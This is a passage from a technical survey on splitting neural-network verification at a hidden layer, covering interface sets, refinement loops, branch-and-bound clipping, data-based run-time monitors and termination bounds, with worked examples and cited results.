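On the plain digits, the loop solved fewer problems than the direct method at every value of ε. In the other six rows, it tied once and solved more problems five times. Of all 1,800 problems, the loop solved 1,559 and the direct method solved 1,528. The average times cover only the problems each method solved, so they somewhat favour a method that does not solve the hard ones.

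"Solved" includes both proofs and successful attacks. Narodytska and colleagues report the two separately only for the photo backgrounds, where almost all of the loop's advantage came from attacks. For ε = 1, 3 and 5, the loop proved 138, 21 and 4 images robust, compared with 138, 20 and 3 for the direct method. The loop found 98 attacks at ε = 3 and 112 at ε = 5, compared with 87 and 101 for the direct method. This makes sense because the loop tests only reachable vectors, so any failure it finds is a real counterexample, whereas proving robustness requires covering all of R.

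### Searching from the suffix

We can also run the loop in the opposite direction:

1. The solver finds a hidden vector for which the suffix fails.
2. It tests whether any permitted input produces that vector. If so, the input is a real counterexample.
3. Otherwise, the core is a set of bits that no permitted input produces together.
4. The loop adds a constraint to the suffix formula that blocks every vector sharing those bits, and returns to step 1.

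This version removes spurious counterexamples, which are vectors that are harmful but unreachable. The property holds once the suffix formula has no solutions left.

On the circuit example, the search from the suffix finds p = 1, q = 0. No input produces this pair, but each value is possible on its own, so the core contains both. Blocking the pair adds the constraint "not p, or q", which completes the proof.

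The search from the prefix might first find p = 0, q = 0. The circuits agree whenever p = 0, so the core can be p = 0 alone, and the loop blocks both settings with that value. The search then finds p = 1, q = 1, where the core can be q = 1. Blocking that core leaves no reachable setting. The blocked settings are those with p = 0 or q = 1, which is the same interface set.

| | Search from the prefix | Search from the suffix |
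| --- | --- | --- |
| Each value found is | reachable | harmful |
| The test | does the suffix fail on it? | does any permitted input produce it? |
| Values removed | reachable but harmless | harmful but unreachable |
| A proof is complete when | no reachable value remains | no harmful value remains |
| Final interface set | everything removed | everything not removed |

The test is much easier when the search starts from the prefix, because it only requires running the suffix on a known vector. When the search starts from the suffix, the test is a realizability check, which can be very hard for a deep prefix. But a search from the prefix must cover every reachable value, even if only a few hidden values would cause a failure. Searching from the suffix may take far fewer rounds if a handful of constraints can exclude all the harmful values.

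For real-valued neurons, the loop has to remove regions instead of bit patterns. It can use a half-space, derived from the suffix, that excludes a failing polytope. It can also take a value that the prefix can reach and use a region around it where the suffix is proved safe.

### Interpolants for real-valued classifiers

Recent tools compute interpolants for real-valued ReLU networks to explain individual decisions. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts from one input and its label. Formula A fixes every input feature to its value in that example, and B is the condition that the network gives some other label. The interpolant is a region containing the example in which every input gets the example's label. It can link several features, such as age and cholesterol in a model of heart-attack risk.

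The shared variables here are the inputs, so the cut is effectively at the input layer. If the cut were at a hidden layer, with A fixing the values there to those of one reachable point and B covering only the suffix, the same method would find a safe region around that point. That region would be the real-valued counterpart of the core in the binarized loop.

Each explanation takes one solver query, but the result depends heavily on which interpolation algorithm the tool applies to the proof. These are the averages for a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 200 neurons:

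| Algorithm, from strongest to weakest result | Inequalities in the formula | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stronger | 927 | 9.2 s |
| strong | 209 | 10.1 s |
| mid | 209 | 10.3 s |
| weak | 209 | 10.4 s |
| weaker | 67,331 | 10.6 s |

The "stronger" algorithm left every pixel fixed at its original value, so its explanations covered only the example itself. The "weaker" one took almost the same time as the three algorithms in the middle but produced formulas over 300 times as long. The time needed to compute an interface set's formula is therefore a poor predictor of how hard the formula will be to use in the suffix proof.

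Labbaf and colleagues shortened some formulas by removing inequalities that the proof didn't need. For the heart-attack model, thorough simplification reduced the "strong" formulas from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but increased the time from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. Simplifying the "strong" formulas for the digit classifier took too long to finish.

Depth is a bigger obstacle. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method never finished on networks with more than four layers. They handled networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons by using the activation pattern of the example being explained. In one version, the solver tries that pattern first. In another, it fixes every neuron to its state in the example and adds the conditions for that pattern to the explanation.

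Trying a likely pattern first would be safe in a split proof because it affects only the order of the search. Fixing the prefix's pattern would generally be unsafe, because although an explanation may leave out inputs with other patterns, an interface set must contain the hidden values those inputs produce.

Kolárik and colleagues also made a first attempt to find constraints on the hidden layers. Their solver looks for a condition that holds at the input, remains true from each layer to the next, and guarantees the right label at the output. These are the same obligations as for a network cut at every layer. The solver guesses conditions from templates and checks them. On two small medical datasets, it mostly timed out unless it fixed the neurons' states, which made it much faster. On the image classifiers, it always timed out.

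## Dividing the hidden values into cases

Half-spaces can't remove points inside the convex hull of R, so they don't help if the suffix fails there. To see this happen, keep the running example's prefix and change the suffix to

y = h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2),

which is the smaller of h1 and h2. The property is that y is at most 0.25. One of the two hidden neurons is 0 for every x, so the network always outputs 0 and the property holds.

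The hull includes (0.5, 0.5), where the suffix outputs 0.5, so no box or polytope can serve as the interface set. The same is true for any limit that is at least 0 and less than 0.5.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, the prefix gives (x, 0), so the interface set can be the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). On this segment h1 − h2 is never negative, so y = h1 − (h1 − h2) = h2 = 0.
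- If x ≤ 0, the prefix gives (0, −x), so the interface set can be the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Here h1 − h2 is never positive, so the suffix's ReLU outputs 0 and y = h1 = 0.

Each segment gets its own suffix query, and both succeed. In general, a tool divides X into parts X1, …, Xk. For each part Xi, it finds a set Ii that contains N1(Xi) and lies inside S. The union of these sets is an interface set for the whole proof. The parts may overlap, as the two in this example do at x = 0, but together they must cover X. Each Ii can be larger than N1(Xi). For example, the boxes [0, 1] × [0, 0.25] and [0, 0.25] × [0, 1] would work as well as the two segments.

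### Where to divide

A tool can divide the input region, the activation patterns of the prefix, or the region at the cut.

Dividing the input region X into smaller boxes is the simplest option. The boxes cover X by construction, and each one usually gives tighter ranges at the cut. This approach also works with any activation function, whereas splitting on neurons is complete only for piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out. But halving all n inputs produces 2^n boxes, which is far too many for an image.

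Even with two inputs, halving may never finish. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes

x + ReLU(y − x),

the larger of two inputs x and y between 0 and 1. The output is at most 1, but bound propagation gives an upper limit of 1.5. Halving the range of x and keeping the upper half lowers this to 4/3. Further halvings bring it closer to 1, but the box that contains the corner (1, 1) always has a limit above 1, because y − x can still be positive or negative there. A single cut along the line y = x settles it: the output is y on one side and x on the other.

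Their tool, DCut, makes cuts of this kind. It picks an undecided neuron, takes the linear bounds on its sum, and cuts the input region along the hyperplanes where those bounds equal zero. If the upper and lower bounds differ, a third part may remain in which the neuron is still undecided. Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that the process ends.

Dividing by the prefix's activation pattern does guarantee that refinement terminates. Within one pattern, the prefix maps a polytope of inputs to a polytope at the cut, which is exactly the part of R that belongs to that pattern. If the property holds, this polytope lies inside S and can serve as the interface set for its case. A complete verifier can then prove the suffix obligation. However, k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k cases.

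The third option is to divide the interface set itself. The number of pieces then depends on how the suffix behaves, not on how many patterns the prefix has. But dividing the set does not by itself remove any spurious counterexamples, because the pieces together still cover the whole set. For each piece, the tool must prove either that the suffix is safe on it or that no input reaches it.

In the example, cutting the square at h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0.25 gives four boxes. In three of them at least one neuron is no larger than 0.25, so the suffix is safe. No input reaches the fourth, [0.25, 1] × [0.25, 1], because x would have to be both at least 0.25 and at most −0.25, so the tool can discard it. The other three boxes form a thick L that contains R.

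### Branch and bound inside an ordinary verifier

Most modern verifiers also divide problems into cases, using a method called branch and bound, but they never choose an interface set. The verifier computes bounds for the whole network and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, usually by fixing one ReLU as on or off, and computes new bounds for each half. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The bounds often show that other ReLUs are fixed in a given case, and *Learning to Split* notes that the verifier then doesn't need to branch on them.

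*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains why splitting on ReLUs suits large networks. Input splits are only a small fraction of the possible splits, so a verifier limited to them may miss the useful ones. The method roughly estimates how much splitting each undecided ReLU would improve the bound, because computing the exact improvement for every candidate would take too long.

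The new running example needs a split even without a cut. Bound propagation can replace the suffix's ReLU(h1 − h2) with the lower line (h1 − h2)/2, which gives

y ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 ≤ 0.5.

No other slope for this line gives a better limit. If the verifier splits on the first hidden neuron, then h1 = x and h2 = 0 in one case, and h1 = 0 and h2 = −x in the other. The output is 0 in both, so two cases are enough, just as in the split proof.

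Throughout this proof the verifier keeps h1 and h2 tied to x, which rules out unreachable pairs such as (0.5, 0.5), but every case involves the whole network. A split proof avoids this, but each piece added to the interface set needs its own suffix proof, which reduces the advantage of splitting. A union therefore works best when many activation patterns of the prefix can share a few pieces.

### Activation patterns in the ACAS Xu proofs

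Gopinath and colleagues had to divide two of their three proofs about the collision-avoidance network. All three properties require the advice "clear of conflict" for some region of inputs. The other property, which they proved in seven minutes instead of 31, needed only one pattern at the fifth hidden layer. The decision tree's pattern was too weak for the suffix proof, so they strengthened it by fixing the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Every permitted input still satisfied the stronger pattern, which means almost every neuron in the layer keeps the same state throughout that input region.

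The other two properties cover more varied situations. Property 2, for example, allows the aircraft's own speed to range from 100 to 1,200, compared with 900 to 1,200 for property 1. The same layer-5 pattern covered more training inputs than any other pattern, but it left out 31% of those in the region for property 2 and 42% of those in the region for property 3.

The researchers divided each of these proofs in two. For the training inputs that fit the pattern, they recorded the on/off states of all neurons up to the fifth layer. They then proved the property separately for each recorded combination, running the checks in parallel.

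To cover the remaining inputs, they computed a box inside the input region of each recorded combination. They then divided everything outside these boxes into parts and checked those in parallel too. A box can safely be too small, since the inputs it misses are checked again.

| | Property 2 | Property 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training inputs that fit the pattern | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
| Time for the recorded combinations | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
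| Longest job for the remaining inputs | 2 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Direct proof with Reluplex | no answer after 12 hours | about 5 hours |

The large improvement comes from dividing the inputs. The learned layer-5 pattern guarantees the right advice only after strengthening, so proving that an input satisfies the original pattern would not have been enough. Each check therefore had to run all the way to the output, and the pattern never served as an interface set for these two properties. For the remaining inputs, the researchers report only the time of the longest job, not the total computing time, so some of the gain may come from running many jobs at once.

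Another of their experiments gives better evidence for dividing at the cut. The learned layer-5 pattern covered 109,417 training inputs, and its strengthened version took five minutes to prove. The researchers also extracted separate patterns for all the earlier layers from 5,532 of those inputs. This produced 3,600 properties, which took about a minute each to prove, or about 60 hours of computing in total. The strengthened pattern covers fewer inputs than the learned one, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how many prefix cases a single region at the cut can replace.

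Strengthening a pattern shrinks the region until the suffix is safe, but doesn't check whether the region still contains every reachable value. In the later Prophecy tool by Gopinath and colleagues, if the solver can't prove a rule for the full region, the tool restricts the hidden values, and then the inputs, to those of a single example. The last check always succeeds, but it covers only one input. In a split proof, every reachable value that a stronger pattern leaves out must be covered by another case.

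### Cutting away part of each case

Splitting on a neuron also provides a linear inequality that can shrink the case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses these inequalities to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. According to the paper, existing verifiers usually compute these bounds once, at the start, and reuse them for every case because recomputing them is too slow. In one of the paper's examples, a full update could take 10 seconds per case, while its faster update takes 0.3 seconds.

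They illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1:

- z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6, which lies between −2 and 22
- z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7, which lies between −13 and 5
- y = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

The property is that y is never negative. When the first ReLU is off, x1 − 7x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 is at most 1. Since x1 is at least −1, x2 is at least 5/7. On this smaller box z2 is at most about −2.7, so the second ReLU is also off and needs no split.

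This is relaxed clipping, which uses the inequality only to shrink the input box. It is quick, but it forgets the inequality itself. On the new box z1 could still be as large as 2, and the verifier can only prove that y is at least −2. Complete clipping keeps the inequality while it bounds each neuron. This gives z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ −3, so both ReLUs output 0 and y is 0 throughout the case. (The property fails in the other case, where x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 give y = 1 − 2 = −1.)

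With one inequality, complete clipping finds the exact bound by sorting the inputs by how much each improves the bound relative to how much of the inequality it uses up. With several inequalities, it adjusts for them one at a time, which is still sound but may not give the best bound. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard linear programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations.

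They added clipping to αβ-CROWN and tested it on three sets of competition problems where the verifier splits the input region. The relaxed version in the table also clips after each split instead of before it, so that each half gets its own smaller box:

| | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subproblems, no clipping | 142.3 million | 7.15 million | 4.44 million |
| Subproblems, relaxed clipping | 66.4 million | 2.56 million | 2.30 million |
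| Subproblems, complete clipping | 5.3 million | 1.53 million | 2.14 million |
| Time, no clipping | 115 s | 281 s | 1,581 s |
| Time, relaxed clipping | 98 s | 150 s | 1,166 s |
| Time, complete clipping | 84 s | 169 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems in the first set by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter. In the third set, it removed 52% of the subproblems and took 80% longer. It verified only one more property for ACAS Xu and no additional ones for the other two sets.

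*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) observes that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of the total time. These results are exceptions, and so are those for DCut. On the ACAS Xu networks, Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a verifier that halves one input range at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of cases, in one instance 17,532 instead of 621,592. But it was faster in only 11.6%, because its linear programs made each subproblem slower to solve.

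Clipping helps most when a verifier would otherwise run out of time. The hardest problem Zhou and colleagues tried concerns the stability of a drone controller. Neither the original verifier nor relaxed clipping finished it within three days, but complete clipping finished in 29 hours, after almost 1.5 billion subproblems.

Clip-and-Verify works on whole networks, but a split proof could use the same calculation to decide where to divide the interface set. In the running example, lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 for the suffix's ReLU show that y is at most h1 and at most h2. A failure therefore requires both h1 and h2 to be above 0.25. Clipping the square with these two conditions leaves the box [0.25, 1] × [0.25, 1], and one query to the prefix shows that no input reaches it.

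## Excluding hidden values on the evidence of data

Every exclusion so far has needed a proof that no permitted input produces the value. Some tools instead leave out hidden values because no recorded input has ever produced them. (CoVeNN also samples hidden values, but a verifier has to prove its bounds before it uses them.)

### Three meanings of "unreachable"

The claim that no input produces a hidden value can mean three things:

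- No numerical input produces it, however large or strange.
- No input in the specified set X produces it. "Spurious" has had this meaning so far.
- No input that the system will meet in use produces it.

Suppose that x in the running example comes from a sensor, and that its readings in use always stay between −0.8 and 0.8, although X allows −1 to 1. The three claims then come apart:

| Hidden value | Produced by some number? | Produced by some x in X? | Produced in use? |
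| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | no | no | no |
| (2, 0) | yes, x = 2 | no | no |
| (0.9, 0) | yes, x = 0.9 | yes, x = 0.9 | no |

A verifier can in principle settle the first two claims, because they depend only on the network and a formal set of inputs. The third depends on the sensor and its surroundings, so recorded inputs can refute it but not prove it.

Treating a recorded limit as proved can make a false property look true, just as a guessed half-space can. For example, the property y ≤ 0.85 is false because x = 0.9 violates it. But every recorded reading satisfies h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8, and the suffix is safe wherever that holds, so a proof that assumes this limit would wrongly conclude that the property is true.

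### A condition that nobody can write over pixels

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses recorded data for a practical reason. They studied a network developed by Audi that reads a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to head for and its orientation. One property they wanted to verify was that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

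The condition on the output is a set of linear inequalities. The condition on the input is hard to write, because X should contain every image of a road that bends to the right. Rain, shadows or a lorry can change thousands of pixels without changing the bend, and no one knows how to describe all these images with constraints on pixel values. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge for such systems.

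Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to stand in for the missing condition. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right, and the second network, the input property characterizer, learns to predict the label from the hidden values at a layer close to the first network's output. They then cut the first network at that layer and asked a solver whether any hidden value h satisfies three conditions:

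- h lies in the interface set I.
- The characterizer answers "bends right" on h.
- The suffix suggests steering to the far left on h.

If no such h exists, the suffix obligation holds for every hidden value that the characterizer accepts. The query does not include the pixels or the earlier layers.

### An interface set built from training images

The simplest sound choice for I is the set of all real vectors, which requires no analysis of the prefix. A smaller sound choice is a set that a verifier has proved to contain the hidden values of every possible image. Both sets include hidden values that no image from a road camera would produce. Cheng and colleagues report that when they started from all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, verification always produced counterexamples far from anything seen in practice, such as images without textures, and experts rejected them.

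They therefore built I from the training images alone. If one neuron's values on these images run from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, I limits the neuron to that range. A new image's hidden values may fall outside I, so they added a run-time monitor, a program that checks these values for each new image while the car is driving and warns if they leave I.

The monitor replaces the prefix proof and tests one input at a time. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe this as assume-guarantee reasoning in which the system checks the assumption during operation. They add that the conditions in which a car should operate often have no complete formal description, only a data set of examples.

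### Why ranges alone were too coarse

A box drawn around recorded values, with one range per neuron, has the same weakness as a box drawn around R, and Cheng and colleagues found that it was often too large for a meaningful proof. In some cases, they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. For five neurons, this adds limits on four differences to the five ranges. These limits are linear inequalities, so the solver can use them directly, and the monitor can compute all the differences in one instruction.

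Recording the difference between neighbouring neurons helps when they rise and fall together. Suppose both hidden neurons in the running example compute ReLU(x), the suffix computes y = h1 − h2, and y must not exceed 0.5. The recorded ranges are both [0, 1], so the box includes (1, 0), where y is 1. The recorded difference is always 0. Requiring this in the suffix proof excludes (1, 0) and makes y equal 0, so the proof succeeds.

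Limits on the differences between adjacent neurons don't exclude the false counterexample in the original network. On the L, h1 − h2 runs from −1 to 1, and the false counterexample (1, 1) has a difference of 0, which is within that range. Excluding it requires a limit on the sum. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is also arbitrary, so the choice of adjacent pairs is arbitrary too. Recording every pair would remove the dependence on order, but a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, only 99 of them adjacent.

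A single convex set may also include large gaps between groups of recorded values. The 2023 tutorial describes an extension that clusters the values and draws a box around each cluster.

### What the Audi proofs guarantee

Using the recorded set, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, but the proof could also have failed because the set was still too large. All the data came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, with variations in the weather and the car's lane.

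For some conditions, the characterizer itself failed. One trained to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a network trained to output a few numbers discards information it doesn't need to compute them, so the layers near the output may no longer contain information about adjacent traffic. Cutting the network earlier might preserve that information, but the suffix proof would then have to cover more layers.

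The successful proof guarantees the following for each image:

**If the monitor is silent and the characterizer answers "bends right", the network does not suggest steering to the far left.**

This is weaker than the original property, which concerns roads that really bend to the right. The characterizer had to classify every training image correctly, but it may misclassify new ones. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it, Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. They also require the network's output to be safe on any training images that the characterizer misses.

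Even when γ is small, the characterizer can miss a large share of right bends. If 5% of images show a right bend and γ is 1%, the guarantee covers 99% of all images, but the characterizer misses one right bend in five. The monitor may not detect these misses, because the hidden values of the missed images can lie well inside I.

### The case for and against leaving out unseen values

The rejected images without textures are the main argument for using recorded data. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, using the image classifier ResNet18. They wanted to prove, for example, that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". They note that most numerical inputs correspond to no meaningful image, and that attempts to verify the network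 on them usually fail without giving a useful counterexample. They cut the network before its last layer and drew boxes around the hidden values of images from the data set.

However, they also acknowledge that nobody knows how to represent the inputs expected in use soundly and completely. A recorded set may leave out hidden values from legitimate images that the data collection missed, as well as values that an attacker can produce by making small changes to an image.

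If such a value falls outside I, the monitor issues a warning and the guarantee no longer applies. This is safe only if the car can respond safely to the warning. An attack that stays inside I is worse because the monitor gives no warning. Suppose an attacker changes an image of a right bend so that its hidden values match those of a recorded left bend. The characterizer outputs "no right bend" and the network steers left. The proof remains correct, but it doesn't cover this case.

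### How often the monitor warns

A set that closely follows the recorded values causes many false alarms. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured this with an earlier kind of monitor. For each label, it stores the activation patterns of the training images that the network classified correctly, and it warns when a new image gives a pattern that isn't stored. To reduce the number of warnings, they also accepted patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. These are the results for handwritten digits, where the network got 1.19% of the validation images wrong:

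| Differences allowed | Images with a warning | Share of these the network got wrong | Share of all errors with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 neuron | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 neurons | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The last column can be calculated from the others and the error rate. Accepting more patterns makes each warning more informative, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. A second drawback in a split proof is that the suffix must also be safe on everything added to the set.

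*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) enlarges the set in a more principled way. For each training input, a verifier computes a guaranteed range for every neuron under all changes up to a chosen size, and the monitor accepts any value within these ranges. On a laboratory race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness or ice, about as often as before. At ten images per second, this means one false alarm every 80 seconds on average, instead of one every 16. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but rarely warned about anything.

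This method also recovers part of an ordinary split proof. If the changes apply to the input, the enlarged set provably contains the hidden values of every input close enough to a training input. These nearby inputs form a formally defined set X. If the suffix is safe on the enlarged set, the property holds for all of X without a monitor. Only inputs further from the training data still need one.

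When the monitor warns about a legitimate image, engineers can add its hidden values to I and repeat the suffix proof. Unlike refinement, this enlarges the set. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tried this approach on a one-tenth-scale car with a camera. Their method keeps the sets that the old proof established at later layers and checks whether the enlarged set still leads into one of them. If it does, the rest of the old proof still applies. In one example, two inputs originally lie between −1 and 1, and the old proof limits a later neuron's value to 12. Raising both upper limits to 1.1 raises the neuron's interval bound to 12.4, but an exact analysis shows its value never exceeds 6.2, so the old limit still holds. In four tests on the car's network, repeating the proof took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time.

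### Regions that contain almost no sentences

Text classifiers give an even clearer example of hidden values that no real input produces. Many use a large network, the prefix, to turn a sentence into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a small network, the suffix, to classify the embedding. *NLP Verification*, by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), studies proofs about the suffix alone. Each proof shows that the suffix gives the same label to every point in a region around some embeddings.

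Such a region contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many sentences of any given length, so almost every point matches no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. (They and others also use the term more broadly. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), for example, it refers to the gap between specifications about the original problem and specifications about vectors.) A tool can't easily go back from a point to a sentence, because the embedding function has no inverse.

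They used two sets of sentences, one with questions about whether the speaker is a robot and one with medical questions. They drew several kinds of regions around the training sentences and measured how many regions a verifier called ERAN could prove. They also generated variations of the sentences and counted how many fell inside any region, proved or not:

| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: variations inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variations inside |
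| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cubes, ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence and its variations | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes give the most proofs but are nearly useless, because a chatbot that warned whenever a question fell outside all of them would flag about 98% of the reworded robot questions and almost all of the medical ones.

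Boxes drawn around actual variations do better than the larger cubes. On the robot questions, the boxes have a similar average volume to the cubes but contain more of the new variations, so shape matters as well as size. Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved 11.69% of these boxes for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical ones. The 47.67% figure overstates what the proofs cover because it includes sentences in the many boxes that neither verifier could prove. The test variations also came from the same kinds of edits that shaped the boxes, so real users' questions might fall inside them less often.

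None of these proofs establishes the prefix obligation for all sentences with a given meaning. That would require a formal description of the meaning and an analysis of the embedding network. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) excludes models as large as BERT, a widely used language model, because verifying them is intractable.

A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the speaker is human, and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the speaker's identity. If this sentence's embedding falls inside a verified region for identity questions, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give it the wrong label. To avoid such errors, Casadio and colleagues move the sides of the box that forms a region inward until it excludes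 every known sentence from the wrong class. This can also exclude sentences from the right class, and it can't remove wrong sentences that are missing from the data.

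## Whether the refinement loop ends and what it costs

The checks and refinements described so far combine into one loop. It starts with a set I that the prefix verifier has proved to contain R, such as a box of guaranteed ranges, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the suffix verifier on I. If it proves that every value in I gives an acceptable output, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise, run the suffix on the hidden value h that the verifier returned. If the output is acceptable, analyse the suffix more precisely and go back to step 1.
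3. Search for permitted inputs whose hidden values are close to h, and run the whole network on them. If one violates the property, stop with a real counterexample.
4. Ask the prefix verifier whether any permitted input reaches the failing region Q around h. If it finds one, stop with a real counterexample.
5. If no input reaches Q, find a set J that contains R and leaves out Q or as much of it as possible. Replace I with the intersection of I and J, and go back to step 1.

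The third exit is "unknown". The tool takes it when the budget of time or memory runs out, or when a query stays undecided.

A counterexample from step 3 or 4 has to lie exactly in X. The field's annual competition no longer allows a tolerance on inputs, because a tolerance enlarges X and a property that holds on X can fail on the larger set (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the running example with a limit of 1 on y, accepting x = 1.0001 would "refute" a property that holds.

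After an "unknown" result, a later run can start from the current I, because it still contains R. The facts about the prefix don't involve the output, so they also apply to any other property with the same X.

### Why new bounds must not replace old ones

Step 5 intersects the new set J with the old set I. Both contain R, so their intersection does too. If the tool replaced I with J instead, hidden values it had already removed could come back.

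Suppose the limit on y in the running example is 2.5, and the prefix verifier has time to bound only one neuron well in each round. In odd rounds it proves h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 2, and in even rounds h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 1. If each box replaces the last, the largest value of h1 + h2 in the box is always 3, and the loop never ends. If the tool intersects the boxes, after two rounds it has the unit square, where h1 + h2 is at most 2, and this completes the proof.

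### Which refinements must end

Removing one point at a time can't finish the running example, because the failing triangle contains infinitely many points. Rounding to standard 64-bit arithmetic leaves about 10^31 points, but removing them all at a billion per second would still take about 300 trillion years.

A tolerance ε limits the number of rounds, because each realizability check that finds no input removes a box extending ε from h in each direction. The next counterexample must then differ from every earlier one by more than ε in at least one neuron. With ε = 0.25, the running example needs at most nine rounds, because its failing points all have h1 and h2 between 0.5 and 1. For n neurons between 0 and 1, the same ε gives a limit of 5^n rounds, which is almost 10 million for ten neurons.

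This argument works only if every failing value is more than ε away from R. Otherwise, the check may return an input with an acceptable output. The tool then has neither a counterexample nor a box to remove, so it has to try a smaller ε.

If each of the n neurons at the cut can take only two values, the loop can remove at most 2^n settings. For 100 neurons, that is about 10^30 settings, so the loop for binarized networks blocks whole groups of them at once.

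Box refinement can make progress forever without getting a proof. Suppose the tool starts the running example with an upper bound of 2 on each neuron and halves the gap to the true maximum of 1 in each round. The bounds become 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and the suffix's output at the corner of the box becomes 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. The output approaches 2, which is above the allowed maximum of 1.5, so no number of rounds is enough.

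The refinement loop ends if it removes the failing values for one suffix activation pattern at a time. A suffix with k ReLUs has at most 2^k patterns, and each region query settles one of them. The earlier suffix with a single ReLU needed two rounds, which is the maximum for its size. If several wrong labels count as violations, the limit is 2^k for each label. The tool has to remove exactly the region it checked, because replacing the result with a surrounding box may bring back some failing values.

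These claims depend on the verifiers in different ways:

| Removed in each round | Must the loop end? | Most rounds | Assumption about the verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One real-valued point | no | no limit | fails even with perfect verifiers |
| A box extending ε from the point | yes, if failing values are more than ε from R | (1/ε + 1)^n for n neurons between 0 and 1 | both decide every query |
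| One setting of a binary layer | yes | 2^n | both decide every query |
| A strip along one side of a box | no | no limit | fails even with perfect verifiers |
| Failing values for one suffix pattern | yes | 2^k | both decide every query |

Verifiers that are sound but sometimes return "unknown" can't make the loop report a false proof, but with them the loop is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer.

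Earlier work on assume-guarantee reasoning had the same requirement. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) presents an algorithm that learns an assumption for systems with random behaviour. Its termination depends on the proof rule being complete, meaning that a suitable assumption exists whenever the property holds. The rule is complete because one component can serve as the assumption about itself. Previous attempts used incomplete rules or algorithms that might not terminate.

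At a hidden layer, R has that role, since it is a valid interface set for every true property. But a tool that can only represent boxes usually can't represent R, so the rule it uses is incomplete, even though the general rule is complete.

### How closely the interface set must follow R

The distance between the network's outputs and the limit determines how much slack an interface set can safely have. Suppose the property is y ≤ c, and every permitted input gives an output of at most c − m, where m is the margin. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the suffix, so moving a hidden value by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d.

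If every point of I is within m/L of some point of R, the suffix obligation holds. To see why, take any h in I and a reachable value r within m/L of it:

N2(h) ≤ N2(r) + L × (m/L) ≤ (c − m) + m = c.

In the running example, y is at most 1 on R and the limit is 1.5, so m = 0.5. The suffix adds h1 and h2, and its output changes fastest along the diagonal, so L = √2 ≈ 1.414. An interface set within 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.35 of the L-shaped reachable set is therefore tight enough. The unit square is too large by this measure, because its corner (1, 1) is a distance of 1 from the nearest reachable point.

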